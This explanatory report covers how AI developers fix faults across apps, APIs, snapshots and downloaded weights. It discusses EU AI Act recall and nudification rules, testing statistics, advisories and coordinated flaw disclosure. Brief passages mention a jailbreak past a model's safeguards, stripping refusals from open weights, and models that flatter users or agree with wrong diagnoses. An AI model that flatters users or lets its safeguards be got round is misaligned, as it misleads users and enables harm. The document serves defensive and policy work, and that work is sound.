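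### Can anyone recall a model?

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, may first open a formal dialogue with the provider. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine.

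The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means trying to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means trying to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Applying these definitions to a model would have very different results in each channel.

| Channel | What the developer could do in a recall | What could remain in use |
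|---|---|---|
| First-party app and API | Shut the model down | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned model on the developer's servers | Shut it down along with its base model | Nothing, though customers lose their product |
| Cloud host | Tell the host to stop, if their contract allows it | The model, until the host acts |
| Downloaded copy | Delete the published files and ask owners to delete theirs | Every copy whose owner does not cooperate |

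Both definitions refer to a measure's aim and don't require it to succeed. A developer could therefore plausibly satisfy a recall request for an open-weight model by removing the files and notifying everyone it could reach, even if thousands of copies stayed in use. Recalling downloaded weights would mainly stop new people from getting the model through official pages. The Commission would have more influence over companies that build products on those copies, because authorities can act against the products.

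Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system, but different authorities supervise different products. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities are generally responsible for products that other companies build on the same model. So two products with identical weights can have different supervisors, and an order against one wouldn't automatically cover the other. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises. Although a developer can change a system prompt in an afternoon, the Office has up to four months to say what it intends to do.

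### The ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban follows the January scandal over Grok's image editing, when X's restrictions reportedly did not cover Grok's built-in assistant (BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026)).

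A provider breaks the rule if its system exists to make such material. It also breaks the rule if three conditions hold together:

- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system.
- Users can get it without significant technical changes.
- The provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Because of the second route, general-purpose image tools have to comply, not only purpose-built apps. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists this among its main takeaways for companies. A company that blocked such images in one part of its service but left them easy to make in another would probably be breaking the law.

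AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that only companies without adequate safeguards should be liable, because no provider can rule out every jailbreak. The final text of the law largely takes that approach, so it matters which safeguards count as adequate. The law's explanation suggests several. Two of them, removing harmful material from the training data and training the model to refuse, change the weights, so they are present in every copy. The others include filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which someone has to set up again in each product.

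The table applies the rule to each channel. Some of the answers are uncertain. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

| Channel | Whom the ban covers |
|---|---|
| First-party app | The company that runs it |
| Product built on an API or a fine-tuned model | The company that offers the product, and probably the model's developer if the API itself counts as an AI system |
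| Cloud host | The host, if it offers a finished system; unclear if it only runs the weights for others |
| Downloaded copy | Anyone who publishes a complete system, even under an open-source license, and any organization that uses one to make such images |
| Private use at home | Not the user, though other laws may apply |

The AI Act's ban on using nudification apps applies only to deployers, and its definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may be committing a crime under national law, but is not breaking the Act. The last row therefore differs from some press accounts, such as *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), which says the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose.

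Downloaded weights are the hardest case. The Act normally exempts open-source systems, but not from this ban. But it treats a model as only one component of a system, so a developer that publishes only the weights could argue that the ban does not apply. Much may depend on what counts as a significant technical change. Retraining a model to remove its refusals probably counts, but deleting a separate filter file probably doesn't, so a developer that relied on such a file would be taking a risk. If people get around the safeguards, the developer has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. For an open release, that might mean publishing a corrected version, which people who had already downloaded the old one could ignore.

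In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) called for the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and also "gateway" sites, which link to AI tools that run elsewhere. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had pages on gateway sites that linked their biography or portrait to an AI tool. A gateway site doesn't need to run a model, so a ban on AI systems may not cover it.

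Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification startup with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them outside the EU, where even that sum would be difficult to collect.

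The Commission can also pressure the services that lead people to these apps. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms and search engines, applies to AI tools inside a service such as X but may not apply to a stand-alone app, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used that law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it. Their answers could lead to measures that make the apps harder to find, but someone who already has an image model on their computer doesn't need any of these services.

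## How can a developer extend a fix to more users and check that it worked?

A developer can extend a fix to more users by moving it from a single product into something more channels share, such as a classifier on its servers or the model's weights. Where the developer controls neither, it has to offer the fix to other people and persuade them to use it. To check that the fix worked, it has to test each channel before and after the change.

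### Choosing where to put the fix

A prompt is the quickest thing to change, but a line written to correct one fault can cause another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how this happened in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, asking for final answers of at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the release on April 16, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The line was meant for Opus 4.7, but it also made Opus 4.6 worse. The change didn't affect API customers, so it couldn't have helped them either.

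A classifier on the developer's servers can cover the app and the API together. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within about three weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The model returned to Anthropic's API, chat app and coding tool on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore it on three other companies' clouds "as quickly as possible".

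The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, as broad classifiers usually do, but the developer can reduce these false positives later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that several weeks of work on another classifier cut the number of biology questions handed to a weaker model by about 85% across the company's products. Classifiers work best on dangers that are easy to define. Flattery is much harder to catch, since even GPT-4o judged it poorly when researchers used it as a grader.

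New weights take longer to prepare, and an alias delivers them only as often as the developer updates it. OpenAI released chat-latest on May 28, 2026, and the next three updates came on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A change of style can reach both channels at once, as it did in May, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on the same day to give fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers. But OpenAI's *Chat Latest* recommends a different model for finished products, so customers who follow that advice don't get these updates.

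Customers on a dated snapshot may not switch to a newer model until the snapshot shuts down. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice of a shutdown, but only three for specialized variants and sometimes two weeks for previews. A developer that found a dangerous fault could give even less notice, but this would break products whose owners weren't ready.

For everyone else, the developer can publish safeguards for other developers to copy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released filter policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, the company's open-weight filter model. They cover six topics, including graphic sexual content, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods, which overlap with what the toy bear Kumma had discussed with testers four months earlier. Other developers can use the policies with other reasoning models, adapt them or ignore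 them. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says its own safeguards go further.

The table compares the options. Speeds are rough, because they depend on the fault and on how much testing the developer does.

| Fix | Typical speed | Reach | Reversal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App prompt | Hours; OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday it decided to act | One product | Easy; the developer deletes the text | Side effects on other tasks |
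| App filter | Days; X restricted Grok's image editing in two steps, five days apart | One product, or one feature of it | Easy; the developer switches it off | People use another route |
| Classifier on all hosted traffic | Weeks, if it needs training; about three for Anthropic | The app, the API and fine-tuned models on the developer's servers | Fairly easy; the developer adjusts or retrains it | It blocks harmless requests |
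| New weights behind an alias | Weeks for new training; about a day for OpenAI to restore old weights | The app and customers who use the alias | Fairly easy; the developer points the name back | New faults arrive without warning |
| New snapshot, with a shutdown date for the old one | Months; OpenAI normally gives three to six | Customers who move to the new snapshot | Customers can go back until the shutdown | Products break, or customers leave |
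| Published prompt or filter | Days to write; adoption may take much longer | Whoever adopts it | Each adopter removes it | Few people adopt it |
| Corrected open weights | Weeks; Perplexity released R1 1776 four weeks after R1 | Owners who download them | Owners can return to the old files | Old copies stay in use |

These fixes work well together. A prompt can limit the damage immediately while the developer prepares new weights. The developer should then test the new weights without the prompt, or it won't know whether they have improved or the prompt is still hiding the fault.

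### What each step adds

Suppose 50% of a model's use is in the chat app, 10% through an API alias, 25% through an older API snapshot, 5% in fine-tuned versions on the developer's servers, and 10% in downloaded copies (all the figures in this example are invented). The fault appears in 2% of answers in every channel, and a fix removes 90% of the faulty answers in each channel it reaches.

Let $q$ be the rate before the fix, $e$ the share of bad answers it removes where it applies, and $R$ its reach. The overall rate afterwards is

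$$Q' = q\,(1 - eR)$$

An app prompt reaches half of all use, so the overall rate falls to $2\% \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.5) = 1.10\%$. The table shows the results for wider fixes.

| Fix | Reach | Rate in the app | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| App prompt | 50% | 0.2% | 1.10% |
| New weights behind the app and the alias | 60% | 0.2% | 0.92% |
| The same, and the old snapshot's users move to the corrected model | 85% | 0.2% | 0.47% |
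| Classifier on all hosted traffic | 90% | 0.2% | 0.38% |

A developer that looked only at its app would see the same 90% improvement in every row after the first. With the prompt alone, the true improvement across all answers is 45%. Out of every million answers, 11,000 would still be bad, including 10,000 outside the app.

As with Grok's filter, extending the fix to more users helps more than perfecting it in the app. An app prompt that removed 99% of the app's bad answers would still leave an overall bad-answer rate of about 1.01%.

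The 0.47% depends on where those users go. If they all switched to another company's model with the same 2% fault, the developer's own overall rate would still drop to 0.56%, because 25% of its use would be gone. But the people who were using its model at the start would get bad answers 0.92% of the time, as they did before the shutdown. The rate would also be higher, averaging about 0.70% over the first year, if customers got six months' notice and waited until the last day to switch.

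The developer can measure most of these shares from its own records, but it has to guess the share for downloaded copies. If they made up 30% of use instead of 10%, and the other channels shrank in proportion, the best result from new weights and a shutdown would be 0.81%. The fault will rarely be equally common in every channel, so the developer should measure its rate in each one separately.

### Testing every channel before and after

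Those measurements can come from a test along these lines:

1. Collect prompts. Start with conversations in which the fault appeared, then add variations on them and some ordinary requests. Keep part of the collection away from the people who build the fix, so that they can't tailor it to the test.
2. Before changing anything, run the prompts in the app, through the alias, on every snapshot still in service, on a few fine-tuned models, on each cloud host and on a downloaded copy.
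3. In the API, run them once with no system prompt and again with several prompts like those customers write, for instance for a support bot, a companion app and a coding agent.
4. Release the fix, wait until the rollout finishes, and repeat everything with the same settings and the same grader. Include a snapshot that should not have changed, as a check on the test itself.
5. Look for new faults, using general tests, harmless requests that the fix might block, and long conversations.

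The empty prompt in step 3 shows how the weights behave with little else influencing them, and the customer prompts show what people are likely to encounter in real products. The app's own prompt can't replace either, because copied prompts did not make the API behave like the app in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Outside evaluators hold prompts back too. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says the nonprofit, which tests AI systems, may withhold some examples from its reports so that it can verify a fix. If a model improves on the published examples but still fails on the hidden ones, the developer has probably not fixed the underlying fault.

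The grading has to treat the channels alike. Chat apps display headings, links and citations that the API returns as plain text or not at all, and these could sway a grader. Wang and colleagues therefore stripped the app's answers down to plain text and graded them with the same software as the API's answers. They also reviewed 1,280 results by hand and agreed with the software on 98.7% of them. They have published their tool, but a company's terms may forbid outsiders from automating use of its app, a restriction that doesn't affect the company itself.

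A developer's employees may not be using the same version as the public. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. An internal experiment complicated the search, and an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A test that opened a new conversation for every prompt would also have missed the bug, since only resumed sessions were affected.

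Two other changes affected Claude Code's users that spring, each with its own dates and set of models. Together they looked like a vague general decline. Results broken down by product, model version and date make such overlapping changes much easier to tell apart than one overall score does.

A test for a fault is also worth keeping after the fix, because it can catch the fault if it returns in a later model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks.

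### How many answers are enough?

A fault that appears in 2% of answers is easy to miss in a small test. To compare a rate $p_1$ before the fix with a rate $p_2$ after it, a tester needs roughly this many answers in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 2% to 0.2%,

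$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0020)}{0.018^2} \approx 523$$

The formula is only approximate when the expected number of bad answers is as low as one, so 600 answers before the fix and 600 after would be safer. A weaker fix needs a much larger test, with about 2,300 answers in each group if the fix only halves the rate, to 1%.

The answers must be fairly independent. Running 120 prompts five times each gives 600 answers but less information than 600 different prompts would, because a model tends to answer the same prompt in similar ways. If $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, the tester needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many answers. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, a test that needs 600 independent answers would need 1,800 answers from 360 prompts. Writing more prompts is usually better than repeating the same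 ones.

A test needs fewer answers if its prompts are chosen to provoke the fault. If the fault appears in 20% of answers to those prompts and the fix lowers that to 2%, 44 answers in each group are enough by the same formula. Such prompts are useful for checking whether a channel has received the fix, but not for measuring how often ordinary users encounter the fault.

Checking a fix across five channels costs little. With 600 short answers per channel before the fix and 600 after, the check needs 6,000 answers. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Sol, these would cost about $34 if all of them went through the API, assuming 300 input tokens and 500 output tokens per answer. Grading, extra system prompts and long conversations would add to that. An outsider testing the app would mainly need time. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate 600 answers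 take 12 hours.

If none of 600 test answers from a channel is bad, the channel's true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.5%.

### What a notice to developers should contain

Some customers will get the fix only if they act, so the developer needs to notify them. The notice should describe the fault, list the affected versions, name the channels that already have the fix, and tell customers on other channels what to do. The table shows a draft notice for an invented model whose fault is agreeing with users' wrong diagnoses.

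| Part of the notice | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Fault | The model agrees with about 20% of wrong diagnoses, and more often in long conversations |
| Affected versions | The snapshot dated March 10, the alias from March 10 to June 2, and all models fine-tuned on that snapshot |
| Already fixed | The chat app since June 1 and the alias since June 2 |
| Not fixed | The March 10 snapshot, its fine-tuned versions, cloud hosts and downloaded copies |
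| What to do | Switch to the June 2 snapshot; owners of fine-tuned models should retrain or correct their own copy |
| Until then | Add the attached line to the system prompt |
| How to check | Run the 50 attached test prompts, which should now produce at most five bad answers |
| Deadline | The March 10 snapshot shuts down on December 2 |

Security advisories for ordinary software similarly tend to give the flaw a public number, list the affected versions and name the version that fixes it, so a company can search its systems for those versions. A list of affected model snapshots would help a business that has forgotten which one its support bot uses.

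Unlike a software flaw, which is usually either present in a version or absent, a model's fault appears at some rate that changes with the prompt. A notice about a model therefore needs to include failure rates and a test. Software patches also tend to be small, whereas a customer who switches to a new model snapshot may get many other changes along with the fix, and has to retest the whole product.

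Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems comes close to a good advisory. It gives the dates of each change, the affected products and models, and the release that contained the last fix, and it states that the API was not affected. But Anthropic published it only after fixing all the problems, seven weeks after the first change.

OpenAI's notice of September 25, 2026, about the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came much faster, when both models were only three days old. OpenAI named the models, mentioned the API and Codex, and told customers what to rerun. It did not say how much worse the models had been or whether other companies' servers had the bug. Its entries for chat-latest on August 6 and October 7 are less useful because OpenAI reported that the underlying model had changed but not how, so customers can't tell what to retest.

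OpenAI already emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, and it could do the same when it finds a fault in a model. It also lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date in a data field. A similar field for known faults could alert a small company that never reads release notes.

Customers will need some tools of their own because OpenAI is closing two that would have helped. It scheduled its Evals service to shut down on November 30, 2026, and recommends Promptfoo, another testing tool. It planned to end reusable prompts on the same date and told customers to move the text into their own code, so a company that wants to adopt a recommended line must now add it to its code.

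### Flaws that affect several companies' models

When a developer fixes a flaw in its own model, other developers' models may still have it. Researchers call such flaws transferable. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that systems with similar training data or designs can share a flaw.

Software companies have handled shared flaws for decades through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the affected companies get time to prepare a fix before the public learns about it. CERT/CC, a coordination center, has organized this work across companies since 1988. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a version for AI that would go beyond security, because harm reporting in AI still relied on improvised arrangements. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) added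 a standard report form and called for a center to pass reports on.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most developed attempt to build a reporting system for AI flaws, compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, the channel and, because laws differ, the user's location. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. A developer could therefore receive an accurate report of bad behavior in Claude and not know whether it came from the website, the API or another company's coding tool.

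Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe their own reporting system in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and produces a report that software can read. The reporter can then choose several recipients at once. They say that telling a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. When the system opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

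How long to keep a flaw secret depends on who could exploit it. Transluce normally tells the developer about a security flaw first and publishes within 60 days. It may also warn other developers and the companies that host the model. For flaws in behavior, such as sycophancy, it decides case by case. This distinction makes sense because attackers can use a published way around a model's safeguards, while a report of sycophancy mostly helps users choose another model.

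*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected companies at once and publish how long each took to fix its models. It identifies two obstacles. Researchers who join a company's reward program often sign secrecy agreements, which may prevent them from warning a second company about the same flaw. Companies may also avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help people sue them. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from notifying customers, although a company that knew of a fault and warned nobody might look worse in court.

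These proposals mainly connect researchers with developers, and developers with one another. They do less for businesses that build products on the models. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning and APIs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) comes closest to a solution. It suggests that organizations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". If the center let customers subscribe as well, a toymaker could follow the tag for the model in its bear and learn of a fault even if the developer never sent a notice. Reports of security flaws, however, would have to stay private until the developer had a fix.
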